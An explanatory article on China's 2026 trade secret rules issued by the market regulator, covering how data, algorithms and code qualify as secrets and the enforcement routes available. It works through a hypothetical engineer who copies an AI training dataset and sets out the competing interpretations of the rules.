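# China's 2026 trade secret rules and their protection of data and algorithms

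## What a trade secret is, and how China protected them before 2026

China's Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets (商业秘密保护规定) are a set of rules that the country's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), issued on 24 February 2026. They took effect on 1 June 2026. The rules list data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the things a company can hold as trade secrets. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China adds data, AI to trade secret rules to block leaks* (2026), the state broadcaster China Central Television called this the first time Chinese law had protected such digital assets as secrets. The rules also drew notice because China was competing with the United States over technology, and because SAMR began a month-long enforcement campaign the day they took effect, with biomedicine, semiconductors and AI among its targets.

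### Secrets, patents and copyright

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business partly because its competitors do not have it, such as a recipe, a list of customers and what they pay, or the settings that make a production line run well. Article 10 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the national statute that defines and forbids trade secret infringement, sets three conditions. The public must not know the information, it must have commercial value, and the right holder (the owner or someone the owner has licensed or authorised) must have taken suitable measures to keep it confidential, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Because of the third condition, a company that leaves its source code on an open server has no trade secret in it, even if the code was expensive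 to write.

To get a patent, an inventor applies to the state and publishes a description of the invention. In return, the inventor gets an exclusive right for a fixed term (20 years for an invention patent in China), which applies even against someone who later has the same idea independently. A trade secret needs no application and can last as long as the information stays secret. But its owner has no claim against a rival who develops the same thing independently or works it out by taking apart a product bought on the open market (reverse engineering). Copyright also needs no application, but it protects the way a work expresses something, not the underlying method. A competitor who writes new code for the same algorithm does not infringe the copyright in the original program.

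People who build algorithms and datasets often choose secrecy because copyright and patents leave gaps. Copyright protects code but not the algorithm it implements. For a dataset, it protects at most an original selection or arrangement, and anyone can use the individual facts. A patent requires publishing the method, and the owner of a patented training method would have little chance of noticing a copy running on another company's servers. Cheng (2026), in *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*, an article in the state-run China Daily, notes that patents may not fully protect models that developers revise repeatedly, whereas secrecy can cover a model's architecture, training methods and optimisation techniques. However, a leak is usually irreversible, because courts can punish the person who published an algorithm but cannot undo what others have learned from it.

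### The ranking of Chinese legal texts

Much of the English-language coverage calls the 2026 rules "regulations". Mark Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, objects to the word in China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China*. In China, a regulation is a particular kind of legal text that ranks above these rules.

The ranking comes from the Legislation Law, available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee adopts laws, which rank below the constitution. The State Council (China's cabinet) makes administrative regulations, which the premier signs. Ministries and agencies such as SAMR issue departmental rules, which the head of the department signs. Article 99 places laws above administrative regulations and departmental rules, and administrative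 regulations above departmental rules. The State Council can also change or annul a departmental rule it finds inappropriate.

Article 91 allows a department to make rules only to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of those, a department may not reduce the rights of citizens and organisations, add to their obligations or increase its own powers. SAMR therefore could not create a new kind of trade secret infringement or set a higher fine by its own decision. Article 1 of the 2026 rules accordingly names the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as their basis, and the article on fines refers back to the fines in that statute. Cohen concludes that the rules govern SAMR's own enforcement work and cannot widen the statute, least of all in civil or criminal litigation. The rules can still matter a good deal in practice, because the statute defines a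 trade secret in one sentence and a local official handling a complaint has to decide what "suitable measures" means for an encrypted database.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally holds the power to interpret laws, and its interpretations have the force of law. In everyday litigation, though, judges get their detailed guidance from judicial interpretations, in which the Supreme People's Court sets out how to apply a statute at trial. Nie (2023), in *On the Rules of Judicial Interpretation*, derives three limits on these interpretations from Chinese legislation and working documents: the court may not create new norms in fields reserved for laws, contradict any law, or issue something plainly inappropriate. Nie argues that the main provision on the subject, Article 119 of the Legislation Law, is too brief and too weak to constrain the court much. The Supreme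 People's Court issued an interpretation on civil trade secret cases in 2020, so judges had modern guidance for more than five years while SAMR's officials still worked from the 1995 rules.

### Three routes for a right holder

China has no separate trade secret act. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes a system built on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and supplemented by the Civil Code, the Labour Contract Law, the Criminal Law and several other statutes. A company that believes someone has taken its secrets can sue, complain to the market regulator, or go to the police.

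Only the civil suit is designed to compensate the company. Under Article 22 of the statute, the court sets damages at the holder's actual loss or the infringer's profit, plus the reasonable cost of stopping the infringement. If the infringement was intentional and the circumstances serious, the court may award up to five times that amount. If neither the loss nor the profit is easy to establish, it may award up to 5 million yuan (about US$744,000). It can also order the infringer to stop.

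Trade secret infringement is hard to prove in China because the evidence is usually in the defendant's files and Chinese civil procedure has no general discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Article 39 of the statute tries to compensate by shifting the burden of proof in two situations. If the holder offers preliminary evidence of its confidentiality measures and reasonably indicates an infringement, the defendant must prove that the information was not a trade secret. If the holder also shows that the defendant had access to the secret and used substantially the same information, the defendant must prove that it did not infringe. Cohen thinks the courts have applied these rules unevenly.

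A complaint to the regulator leads to administrative enforcement. Officials investigate, and if they find an infringement, they order it to stop, confiscate the illegal gains and impose a fine. The fine goes to the state, and the complainant receives no damages. However, if an offender cannot pay everything it owes, Article 34 of the statute puts any compensation owed to the victim ahead of the fine. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, which sells advice on such cases, recommends this route to companies that need to halt misuse fast or secure evidence they could not seize themselves.

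The criminal route carries the heaviest penalty, up to ten years in prison. China Briefing puts the threshold at 300,000 yuan (about US$45,000) in losses or illegal gains, and warns that a company loses control of the matter once police and prosecutors take over. A right holder can also combine the routes. Suppose an engineer leaves a chip designer for a competitor and takes the design files. The chip designer might first complain to the regulator, to stop the competitor from using the files and to get the evidence on record, and then sue for damages. If the regulator suspects a crime, Article 27 of the 2026 rules requires it to refer the case to the judicial authorities.

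### From the 1993 statute to the 2026 rules

Cohen calls the Anti-Unfair Competition Law of September 1993 China's first modern trade secret statute. Two years later SAMR's predecessor, the State Administration for Industry and Commerce, issued the Several Provisions on Prohibiting Infringement of Trade Secrets, 12 articles to guide its own officials. It amended these rules slightly in 1998, and they then stayed in force for more than 27 years. In *The Protection of Trade Secrets in China*, written for a European Commission helpdesk, Albrecht (2026) writes that trade secrets in 1995 were mostly paper documents such as blueprints and customer files. According to Cohen, the agency had largely domestic disputes in mind, including those over employees who took secrets to a competitor.

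The 1995 text was unclear about whom and what it protected. It defined right holders as "citizens", legal persons and other organisations, which seemed to leave out foreign individuals. China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and accepted its agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to treat foreigners no worse than their own nationals. The United States raised the point there in 2002. Information also had to be of practical use to qualify, so it was unclear whether records of failed experiments were protected. A drug company may spend years learning which compounds do not work, and a competitor that obtains this knowledge can skip those years.

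Legislators dropped the practical-use requirement from the statute in November 2017. A further amendment, passed and effective on 23 April 2019, widened the list of forbidden acts and introduced the shifts in the burden of proof.

The United States was pressing for such changes at the time. In the Phase One trade agreement, signed in January 2020, China made commitments on the scope of forbidden acts, the burden of proof, and the protection of confidential information that companies give to officials. The agreement is unlikely to be the source of the burden-shifting rule, since China had put that rule into its statute about nine months earlier. But the trade talks were under way by then and may well have influenced both. Cohen partly credits American pressure for the changes to the statute, and considers domestic legislative reform the more important influence on the 2026 rules.

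The 1995 rules were badly outdated once the statute was amended. SAMR published a replacement draft in September 2020, with a consultation notice inviting comments until 18 October. The law firm CMS explains in *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026) that SAMR then suspended the project to align the rules with the next revision of the statute, which legislators did not adopt until June 2025. SAMR opened a second consultation on 25 April 2025, two months before that vote, with comments due by 25 May. It described the new rules as "an urgent need", as translated in National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases RFC for Regulations* (2025). The final text followed ten months later. Cohen sees no political motive behind the delay.

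The statute was last revised on 27 June 2025, with effect from 15 October 2025, according to *Law of the People's Republic of China on Countering Unfair Competition*, a page on NPC Observer, a site that tracks the national legislature. Cohen gives 2019 as the latest amendment, but the 2026 rules confirm the later date. They cite Article 26 of the statute for their fines, which were in Article 21 until the 2025 revision. NPC Observer also points out that an earlier China Briefing article wrongly credits the 2025 revision with the burden-of-proof rule, which dates from 2019.

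Cohen's mistake barely affects his argument, because the 2025 revision changed little about trade secrets. Wei (2025), in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, compares the old and new texts, and the definition of a trade secret and the list of forbidden acts are identical in both. Luo Wen, the head of SAMR, told legislators in December 2024 that the statute's framework was broadly sound. His examples of problems were commercial bribery and online platforms that use data, algorithms and platform rules to compete unfairly.

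A few changes affect right holders. A court can now base damages on the infringer's profits even when the holder's loss is easy to calculate, and multiplied damages now require intent rather than malice. A new Article 40 extends the statute to conduct abroad that disrupts competition in China and harms businesses or consumers there. Legislators also banned the use of fraud, coercion or circumvention of technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. This ban is separate from the trade secret articles and applies whether or not the data are secret.

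The fines for trade secret infringement changed in one respect only: the minimum for serious cases doubled.

| Text | Fine in an ordinary case (yuan) | Fine in a serious case (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 rules | 10,000 to 200,000 | no separate range |
| Statute, 2019 text | 100,000 to 1 million | 500,000 to 5 million |
| Statute, 2025 text | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 5 million |
| 2026 rules | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 5 million |

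Officials could already impose a fine of 5 million yuan in a serious case in 2020. A law outranks a departmental rule, so the statute's figures applied as soon as legislators enacted them. CMS, China Briefing and Albrecht compare the new 5 million yuan maximum with the 200,000 yuan in the 1995 rules, but the 2026 rules did not cause this 25-fold increase.

The 1995 rules gave officials outdated guidance on how to handle a case. According to Albrecht, the statute and the courts had moved on to modern standards but officials had no matching instructions, so a company whose position would have held up in court could struggle to enforce it through the regulator.

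## What the 2026 rules protect, forbid and allow

The 2026 rules give officials instructions they previously lacked. Articles 5 to 9 define a trade secret, Articles 10 to 14 describe the ways of infringing one, and Article 15 lists conduct that is normally lawful. Most of the later articles concern complaints, investigations and fines.

The Chinese text, which SAMR issued as Order No. 126, is authoritative. China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) provides a full English translation. It stays close to the original but uses "business information" for two Chinese terms. The first, 经营信息, means information about running a business, such as prices and customers. The second, 商业信息, means commercial information of any kind, including technical information. As a result, the translated Article 6 seems to apply the secrecy test only to business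 information, but the Chinese article also applies it to technical information.

An invented case helps to show how the articles work together. A company in Suzhou sells software that finds defects in photographs of circuit boards, and Lin is one of the engineers who train the AI model behind it. In her last week at the company, she copies three things from its server to her private cloud drive:

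- a dataset of 200,000 photographs, which the company downloaded from public websites and then spent a year cleaning and labelling
- the code that trains the model
- the logs of 60 training runs that failed

Lin signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined. Only nine people can log in to the server, which records every download, and nobody gave Lin permission to copy files to her own storage. A month later she starts work at a rival that is developing a similar product.

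### Technical and business information

Article 5 repeats the statute's three conditions (secrecy, commercial value and suitable confidentiality measures) and applies them to technical, business and other commercial information. Technical information includes formulas, materials, product structures, samples, production processes and methods, along with data (数据), algorithms (算法), computer programs (计算机程序) and code (代码). Business information includes ideas, plans, management, sales and financial information, customer information and also data. For example, temperature readings from a production line would be technical data, and a record of past orders would be business data. Both can be trade secrets, and the distinction mainly affects which office handles a complaint, since Article 3 generally sends technical cases to regulators at city level or above.

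Each list ends with the word 等, roughly "and so on", so information can qualify even if neither list names it. SAMR took most of the wording from the Supreme People's Court's 2020 interpretation on civil trade secret cases. It added "code", which was not in SAMR's April 2025 draft.

The lists only identify the kinds of information that can become trade secrets. Data and algorithms must still meet the same three conditions as any other information, as China Daily reported when the rules took effect. An algorithm from a textbook, for example, is technical information under Article 5, but it cannot be a trade secret because it is publicly known.

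Customer information includes names, addresses and contact details, as well as customers' buying habits, intended purchases and the content of their dealings. The April 2025 draft set two limits, both copied from the court's interpretation. A company could not claim a customer as a trade secret merely because the two had done business for a long time. And if a customer had dealt with a company out of trust in a particular employee, and freely chose to follow that employee to a new firm, the employee had not used improper means. SAMR left both limits out of the final rules. The limits still bind judges in civil cases, and officials could reach the same result by applying the general tests, but officials have no explicit instruction to do so.

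All three of Lin's files fall within Article 5. The article names data and code, and the logs are a form of technical data.

### Not publicly known

Under Article 6, information is secret if people who work in the relevant field do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it. A training method that machine-learning engineers commonly use is therefore not secret, even if most people outside the field would not understand it.

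Article 6 lists five situations in which information counts as public:

- It is common knowledge or standard practice in the field.
- It concerns only the size, structure, materials or simple combination of parts of a product, and specialists can learn it by looking at one on sale.
- Someone has published it in print or other media.
- Someone has made it public at an open talk, exhibition or similar event.
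- Specialists can obtain it through some other public channel.

Officials apply the test as of the time of the alleged infringement. Albrecht points out that this stops an infringer from publishing a secret and then arguing that it is no longer secret.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *China Strengthens Trade Secret Protections* (2026), considers this test much easier to meet than the old one. The 1995 rules required right holders to prove that information was not available through public channels, and many complaints failed before officials reached the substance. Part of that difficulty remains because, under the last item on the new list, information that specialists can find through a public channel still counts as public, no matter how few of them have looked.

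That item also helps clarify an ambiguity in the Chinese text of Article 6, which joins "generally know" and "easily obtain" with 和 ("and") inside a negative. This could mean that information stops being secret only when specialists both know it widely and can get it easily. DLA Piper and China IP Law Update both translate 和 as "or", and the list supports that reading, because easy access through a public channel is enough on its own to make information public.

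The last paragraph of Article 6 is especially important for datasets. New information produced by organising, improving or processing public information counts as secret if specialists do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it. Lin's dataset probably qualifies on this basis. Anyone can download the original photographs, and the company has no claim to them, but a competitor could not easily reproduce a year of corrections and labels. The dataset would probably not qualify if the company had only put the photographs in one folder and removed duplicates with a standard program, since a specialist could do the same in an afternoon.

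The training code probably includes open-source software, which is public, but the parts the company wrote itself can be secret. The company has never published the logs, so they count as secret unless they contain only what specialists in the field already know.

### Commercial value

Under Article 7, information has commercial value if it has actual or potential worth and can bring the right holder a commercial benefit or a competitive advantage. The article's examples include higher revenue, more users, lower costs, shorter development times and a better reputation. CMS notes that the old test referred to economic benefits, while the new one also covers advantages that do not directly produce income.

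Interim results, data from failed experiments and failed technical proposals can also have commercial value if they meet this standard. The April 2025 draft mentioned only interim results. SAMR added failed experiments and proposals in the final version, which removes the doubt the 1995 rules had left.

SAMR made two other changes to the draft. The draft required information to derive its value from being unknown to the public. The final Article 7 drops this requirement, so information that would be just as useful if everyone had it can pass the value test, although it must still be secret. The draft also listed the money a company had spent on acquiring or developing information as a sign of value, provided that the spending led to a competitive advantage. The final list omits this, so the Suzhou company would need to explain what its dataset achieves as well as what it cost. It could show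 that its software finds more defects when trained on the cleaned photographs.

Ten of the logs that Lin copied might show, for example, that the model stops learning when engineers use a certain combination of settings. A competitor without the logs might need weeks of computing time to discover this. But a log that shows only that a power cut interrupted the training would have no value.

### Suitable confidentiality measures

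Article 9 requires the right holder to take reasonable measures to prevent disclosure. The measures must suit the nature of the secret, the file or object that contains it (the rules call this a carrier) and its commercial value. The article then lists eight kinds of measure:

- signing confidentiality agreements or adding confidentiality clauses to other contracts
- telling employees, former employees, suppliers, customers and visitors to keep information confidential, through company rules, training or written notices
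- restricting access to workshops, laboratories, offices and similar places
- using technical measures for remote work and cross-border cooperation, such as graded access, data masking and operation logs
- labelling, classifying, isolating or encrypting secrets, or limiting who can reach them
- restricting the use of computers, networks and storage devices, including copying
- requiring departing employees to return or delete what they hold and to keep it confidential afterwards
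- any other reasonable measure

Graded access means people can open only the files their role requires. Data masking hides or replaces sensitive details, so a contractor abroad could test a program on customer records without seeing customers' names. An operation log records who opened, changed or copied a file, and when. SAMR added this item on remote or cross-border work after the April 2025 draft, which had no separate provision for it.

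Several accounts describe these measures as obligations. Free Malaysia Today reported that companies must now limit file access, hide sensitive details and track user activity. Cheng (2026) called the remote-work measures "confidentiality requirements" in *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect*. Albrecht wrote that companies must now be able to demonstrate access controls, logging and masking.

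The Chinese text does not require companies to adopt confidentiality measures. Article 9 lists situations that count as (属于) such measures. SAMR also softened the provision on companies' own precautions. The draft stated that businesses should (应当) take responsibility for protecting their trade secrets and adopt effective measures, but in Article 4 of the final rules SAMR only encourages (鼓励) them to do so. The fines apply to people who infringe trade secrets, not to companies that protect their own secrets badly. A company that takes no precautions breaks none of these rules, but it has no trade secret to enforce. Other Chinese laws on data security may still impose duties on it.

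The rules do not settle how many measures are enough. Article 9 lists a signed agreement as a measure, so a company could argue that an agreement is sufficient by itself. But the article also requires measures that suit the secret, and a single agreement may be too little for a company's most valuable code. Under the April 2025 draft, any one of the listed measures could suffice if it would normally prevent a leak, but SAMR removed this test. DLA Piper says the list is not mandatory, but warns that courts may reject a claim that rests only on a broadly worded confidentiality agreement.

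In China IPR, Mark Cohen contrasts the list with the American approach, in which courts decide case by case which measures are reasonable. Chinese officials can start from a set of examples, which should make their decisions more predictable but could also tempt companies to adopt the listed measures without asking whether they would work.

The Suzhou company should pass this test comfortably. It has a signed agreement, a restricted server and a record of downloads, and the last two protect these files in particular. Lin still copied them, but Article 9 requires only reasonable measures.

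### Taking a secret

Articles 10 to 13 apply to "operators", which Article 2 defines as people and organisations that make or trade in goods or provide services. An employee like Lin might not fit that definition, but she cannot avoid liability for that reason, because Article 14 treats the same acts as infringement when any other person or organisation commits them.

Article 10 prohibits obtaining a trade secret by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means. It then describes four kinds of conduct in more detail:

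- accessing, possessing or copying documents, objects or materials under the right holder's control without authorisation, or beyond it, if they contain the secret or someone could derive it from them
- paying, threatening or deceiving employees, former employees or others to get the secret
- entering the right holder's office systems, servers, mailboxes, cloud drives or accounts without authorisation, or using malicious programs or security flaws to get the secret
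- downloading or sending the secret, without authorisation, to a mailbox, cloud drive or device that the right holder does not control

The last item describes what Lin did. The company had given her a login, but permission to use files on its server does not include permission to move them to a private drive. The item covers people who have no authorisation, who go beyond it, or whose authorisation has expired. China Briefing's *China Trade Secret Protection* (2026) counts a USB stick among the devices that the right holder does not control. Legal Daily's *2024年以来查办侵犯商业秘密案件383件* (2026), a report in a state-run legal newspaper, lists private downloads and use beyond one's permissions as forms of improper acquisition.

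Lin has therefore infringed as soon as the files reach her drive, even if she never opens them again. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *China updates administrative trade secret protection* that this lets regulators intervene before anyone uses or discloses the secret. Early action could help the company a great deal, because the regulator may be able to get the files deleted before the rival sees them.

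Article 10 does not require bad intent for this kind of infringement. The word 擅自 means acting without permission, whatever the motive. An engineer who sends code to a personal mailbox to finish work at the weekend could therefore fall within the article if the employer had not allowed it. For another act, the unauthorised copying of documents and materials, the draft had required that the copying be done to obtain the secret. SAMR also deleted that requirement.

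### Using a secret and breaking a confidence

Article 11 forbids anyone who has obtained a secret by improper means from disclosing it, using it or letting others use it. Telling even one outsider counts as disclosure, as does making the secret public. A person uses a secret by applying it directly, applying a modified or improved version, or changing their business activities because of what it shows.

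The third form applies to Lin's logs. If the rival trains a model on the dataset, it uses the data directly. If it rewrites parts of the training code and runs the new version, it uses a modified secret. The logs contain nothing the rival would put into a product. But if its engineers read them and cancel ten experiments that would have failed, they have adjusted their work on the basis of the secret. This is use under Article 11, although it would be hard to detect from outside because the only result is that the rival avoided certain mistakes.

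Article 12 forbids people who learned a secret legitimately from disclosing it, using it or letting others use it in breach of a duty of confidence. The duty can come from an employment contract, a confidentiality agreement or a sales contract. Even without an explicit clause, good faith may require confidentiality because of a contract's nature and purpose, or because of trade customs and business ethics. A right holder can also create the duty by telling people to keep information confidential, including those who learn it while developing, producing, inspecting or certifying a product. For employees and business partners, clear company rules or reasonable security measures can also create the duty.

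Lin learned many details of the training process while doing her job. Article 10 does not apply to what she remembers, because she acquired it properly. But if she describes a secret part of the process to her new colleagues, she may breach Article 12. The lack of a signed agreement would not excuse her if the staff handbook clearly told her to keep such information confidential.

### The new employer and other third parties

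A company that obtains secrets through someone else's employees can infringe in two ways. Article 13 covers encouraging or helping an employee to take the secrets, and Article 14 covers accepting or using them when the company knows or should know where they came from.

Article 13 prohibits instigating, inducing or helping others to breach their duties of confidence. The encouragement can be explicit or implied, and the reward can be money or the promise of a job. CMS reads the article as a response to employers who require applicants, openly or by hints, to bring secrets from their last job. The rival would breach this article if its hiring manager promised Lin a senior post on condition that she "came with her data". It would also breach it if it should have realised what Lin was doing and still gave her money, technology or equipment for it, such as computers to run the copied code.

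Suppose instead that Lin offered the files on her first day without the rival asking for them. Article 14 applies if the rival accepts or uses them when it knew, or should have known, that she had taken them improperly. To decide what a third party should have known, officials consider how confidential the information was, whether the source and method of obtaining it were reasonable, the price, the third party's relationship with the right holder, industry practice, and any other factors that seem relevant. The April 2025 draft contained the same "should have known" standard but gave officials no factors for applying it.

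Most of these factors count against Lin's new employer. The files came from a new employee's private cloud drive and had belonged to a direct competitor, and companies in this business do not normally give away labelled datasets and training code. The new employer also paid nothing for a year's work. Price would matter more if it had bought the dataset from a data broker. A normal market price and documents showing a plausible origin would then support its claim that it had no reason for suspicion, whereas a very low price should have led it to ask questions.

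China Briefing advises employers to have new recruits confirm in writing that they have kept no confidential material from their previous job. The form helps to show that the company took care, but it would not help much if the company's engineers later opened files with a competitor's name on them and kept using them. Article 14 covers anyone who "still" (仍) uses a secret while knowing of the infringement, so an employer or buyer that was innocent at first could become liable if it learned of the infringement and kept using the secret. Albrecht adds that the article also creates a risk for investors, because a company that buys another business may become liable for secrets that business uses if it should have recognised the problem.

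### What the rules allow

Article 15 lists four kinds of conduct that generally do not infringe a trade secret, followed by a catch-all for other lawful acts. The word "generally" (一般) is another late addition, absent from SAMR's draft. Conduct that matches one of the descriptions should usually be safe, but officials can now find infringement in an unusual case.

**Independent development.** A company may use what it discovered or developed itself. The rival could download the same public photographs, pay its own staff to label them and end up with a very similar dataset. Dated records would help it prove this, particularly if the work began before Lin arrived.

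**Reverse engineering.** A company may take apart, measure or analyse a product that it obtained through public channels. The rival could buy a copy of the Suzhou company's software and study how it works. SAMR dropped the draft's requirement that the product be "lawfully" obtained, but the reference to public channels still excludes a stolen prototype. Cohen sees the reverse engineering exception as a way to help technology spread within China. The exception covers technical information about the product, so it would not excuse using Lin's logs to learn how the software was developed.

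**General knowledge of former employees.** Former employees may use the general knowledge, skills and industry experience they gained at a company, as well as industry information from public sources. Lin can use her understanding of how to train image models and tell colleagues that poor labels often cause poor results. But the exact settings at which her old employer's model failed are much more specific, and repeating them from memory could breach Article 12. The rules provide no test for the many cases in between. The exception names only former employees, so someone who does paid work for a competitor while still employed cannot rely on it directly.

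**Reports to the authorities.** The final rules let anyone disclose trade secrets to state bodies, or to statutory organisations with administrative functions, to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest. The draft limited this exception to the right holder's employees, former employees and business partners. Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, considers this exception and the one for former employees the two most significant.

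Suppose Lin believed that the dataset contained faces and names the company had collected illegally, and gave a copy to a regulator. Article 15 should cover that disclosure. It does not mention disclosure to journalists or the public, or the earlier step of copying the evidence to a private drive, which Article 10 prohibits. An official could reasonably treat the copying as part of the report, but an employee could not be very sure of that.

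### Facts that would change the result

On the original facts, Lin infringes when she copies the files, and her new employer infringes if it uses them when it knows or should know where they came from. A small change in the facts can change whether one of them infringes without affecting the other.

| Changed fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The company had posted the labelled dataset online before Lin copied it. | The dataset is public and Lin may take it. The code and logs remain protected. |
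| A university publishes an equally good dataset a month after Lin copies hers. | Lin's copying still infringes, because the data were secret at the time. If the rival starts using the data only after the publication, it has a much better defence. |
| Everyone in the building could open the server, and the company never told its staff that the files were confidential. | The company took no suitable measures and has no trade secret, even if Lin knew how valuable the files were. |
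| The company introduced passwords and agreements only after Lin had left. | The result is probably the same, since those measures could not have prevented her from taking the files. |
| Lin deletes everything before she starts her new job. | Lin has still infringed by copying the files. The rival has done nothing wrong. |
| The rival had finished its own dataset before it hired Lin, and never opens hers. | The rival may use its own dataset. Lin has still infringed. |

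The position is less clear if Lin's manager had allowed her to keep copies on her private drive so that she could work from home, because the copying was then not improper. Article 10 covers downloads and transfers made after an authorisation has expired, but it does not clearly cover keeping a copy made earlier with permission. It also forbids unauthorised possession of documents and other carriers under the right holder's control, but Lin's own drive is not under the company's control. Article 12 would forbid her to use or disclose the files, but if she did neither, the company might have difficulty showing an infringement. An instruction to delete the files on departure, one of the measures in Article 9, would at least make her duty clear.

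It is also unclear whether the rules protect a dataset that the company itself gathered illegally. SAMR's draft excluded trade secrets from protection if they broke the law and harmed national or public interests. The final rules dropped this exclusion, so an official would have to look elsewhere for an answer.

If the dataset fails the secrecy test, the company may still have a claim under the statute's separate ban on obtaining other businesses' data by fraud, coercion or circumvention. 钟 and 易 write in *中国修改反不正当竞争法，2025 年 10 月 15 日起施行* that the ban also covers using such data. The ban might help if the rival had broken through a login page to collect the photographs. The claim would be weaker in Lin's case, because she opened the files with a password the company had given her.

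## Four readings of the rules

Officials, lawyers and journalists mostly agree on what the 31 articles contain but disagree about why SAMR wrote them and how much they change. SAMR and the state media present them as needed protection for digital assets. Mark Cohen sees an overdue update of one agency's procedures. Law firms and business advisers expect companies, including foreign ones, to gain a quicker remedy against theft. Several news organisations and policy analysts see an effort to keep AI technology and the people who build it from leaving China.

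### The official case

One reason SAMR gave in a note published with the April 2025 draft was an instruction from the Communist Party. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a "trade secret protection system", the first time it had done so in a general programme of reform. SAMR resumed its suspended work on the rules in August 2024, a month after the party's decision and ten months before legislators finished revising the statute. The party's decision therefore seems to explain the restart better than the statute's progress does.

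The note also gives practical reasons. Officials needed instructions that matched the amended statute. Companies were keeping more of their secrets in digital form, which made the secrets technically harder to guard and cases harder to investigate. SAMR also wanted Chinese rules to match those of other large economies and the standards in multilateral trade agreements.

By the time the rules took effect, the digital argument had become the leading one. Free Malaysia Today reported that in late May 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, wrote that data, algorithms, programs and code had become companies' core trade secrets, and that electronic intrusion and remote scraping (automated copying of data over the internet) now often threatened them. Legal Daily printed almost the same sentence three months later. Both state newspapers seem to have been repeating an official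 explanation, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

The explanation is still reasonable. A company that trains AI models may have few physical assets to steal, and someone with the right password can copy its most valuable assets in minutes. In China Daily on 4 June, Cheng connected the rules with competition in generative AI, where firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are trying to make their models better and cheaper to run. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that naming digital assets in the rules gives companies a clearer basis for protecting them and should encourage more investment in research. He suggested that such assets may now deserve the protection once reserved mainly for factories, patents and industrial know-how.

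In a commentary on 5 June, the provincial newspaper Fujian Daily argued from a company's point of view that manufacturers had found it hard to protect recipes and business records, and even harder to protect algorithm code, AI training data or the results of failed experiments. Like China Central Television and China Daily, it described the protection of such information as a first.

The other half of the official case is procedural. At a SAMR press conference on 18 August 2026, Yao Lei, head of the agency's bureau responsible for unfair competition, said the rules better equip the agency to deal with three difficulties that Chinese right holders often complain of: producing evidence (举证难), getting a case opened (立案难) and getting an infringement recognised (认定难).

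The Suzhou company whose engineer, Lin, copied its files could face all three. It would need evidence of what she took, but the copies are on her private drive. It would then have to persuade a local office to open a case, and an official with no training in machine learning might hesitate. Even after an investigation, the office might doubt that 200,000 labelled photographs from public websites could be a secret.

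According to Yao, SAMR responded by describing more precisely what a right holder owns and which situations count as infringement. Article 18 sets out what evidence complainants should submit. Yao also called administrative enforcement fast and efficient. He said cases in Shanghai and Jiangsu in which regulators had acted for foreign-invested companies had strengthened foreign investors' confidence.

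### Mark Cohen's case for an administrative update

Cohen published his analysis on his blog, China IPR, in March 2026, before the rules took effect. He called the rules "an administrative modernization" and did not consider them a major change in the law. He argues that, as departmental rules, they cannot widen the statute, so whether an algorithm can be a trade secret in a Chinese court depends on the statute and the Supreme People's Court.

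SAMR does not dispute the rules' rank. Yao said that they add detail "at the level of departmental rules", and according to the drafting note, SAMR borrowed from the court's 2020 interpretation so that officials and judges would use the same concepts. The disagreement is about emphasis, with Yao and the state newspapers stressing what the new text names and Cohen stressing the older law it depends on. The law firm Hogan Lovells also distinguishes the scope of the rules from that of the statute, and expects the rules' impact to become clear only as enforcement practice develops.

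Cohen's historical argument concerns the forces behind the text. Writing in China IPR, he identifies three:

- changes to the statute, which he calls the most important influence
- international engagement, including American pressure
- China's own technological and economic development, which brought more job changes, digital theft and leaks by insiders

Elsewhere in the article he suggests that this last factor was perhaps the most significant in changing the regulator's approach. The two rankings do not quite match, but both put domestic causes ahead of foreign ones. In his summary, he says more cautiously that changes in Chinese intellectual property law owe "at least as much" to domestic economic change as to foreign demands.

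The drug industry is his main example. A drug maker's cell-culture techniques, formulation details and quality controls may never appear in a patent, so as Chinese firms do more research of their own, they have more to lose from a leak. Failed experiments matter for the same reason. American officials had raised their protection in a bilateral dialogue on innovation, but Cohen believes the subject never reached the high-level trade talks. Chinese legislators nevertheless made it possible to protect them in 2017 by deleting the requirement that a trade secret have practical use. The government has also begun urging research institutes to be brave enough to tolerate failure.

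Cohen's comparison of the 1995 and 2026 rules allows for a larger foreign role than his summary suggests. He lists ten features and finds some connection between seven of them and the WTO, the Phase One agreement or earlier talks between the two governments. The other three are the legal status of the rules, the reverse engineering exception and the examples of confidentiality measures. He also traces all ten to earlier Chinese law or court practice, though some of that law changed during the trade talks.

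The text matters even as an administrative update. Cohen argues that day-to-day intellectual property protection in China often depends on administrative rules, how officials investigate and what their agencies can do. He hopes the new rules will attract foreign right holders to a procedure they have long overlooked.

### What practitioners expect right holders to gain

Lawyers and business advisers have written mostly for companies that might need to use the rules. The text's legal rank matters less to these companies than whether a complaint will produce a result. In *China's Biggest Trade Secret Reform in 30 Years*, written for a European Commission helpdesk that advises small companies, Xu (2026) expects a "clearer and more efficient administrative pathway".

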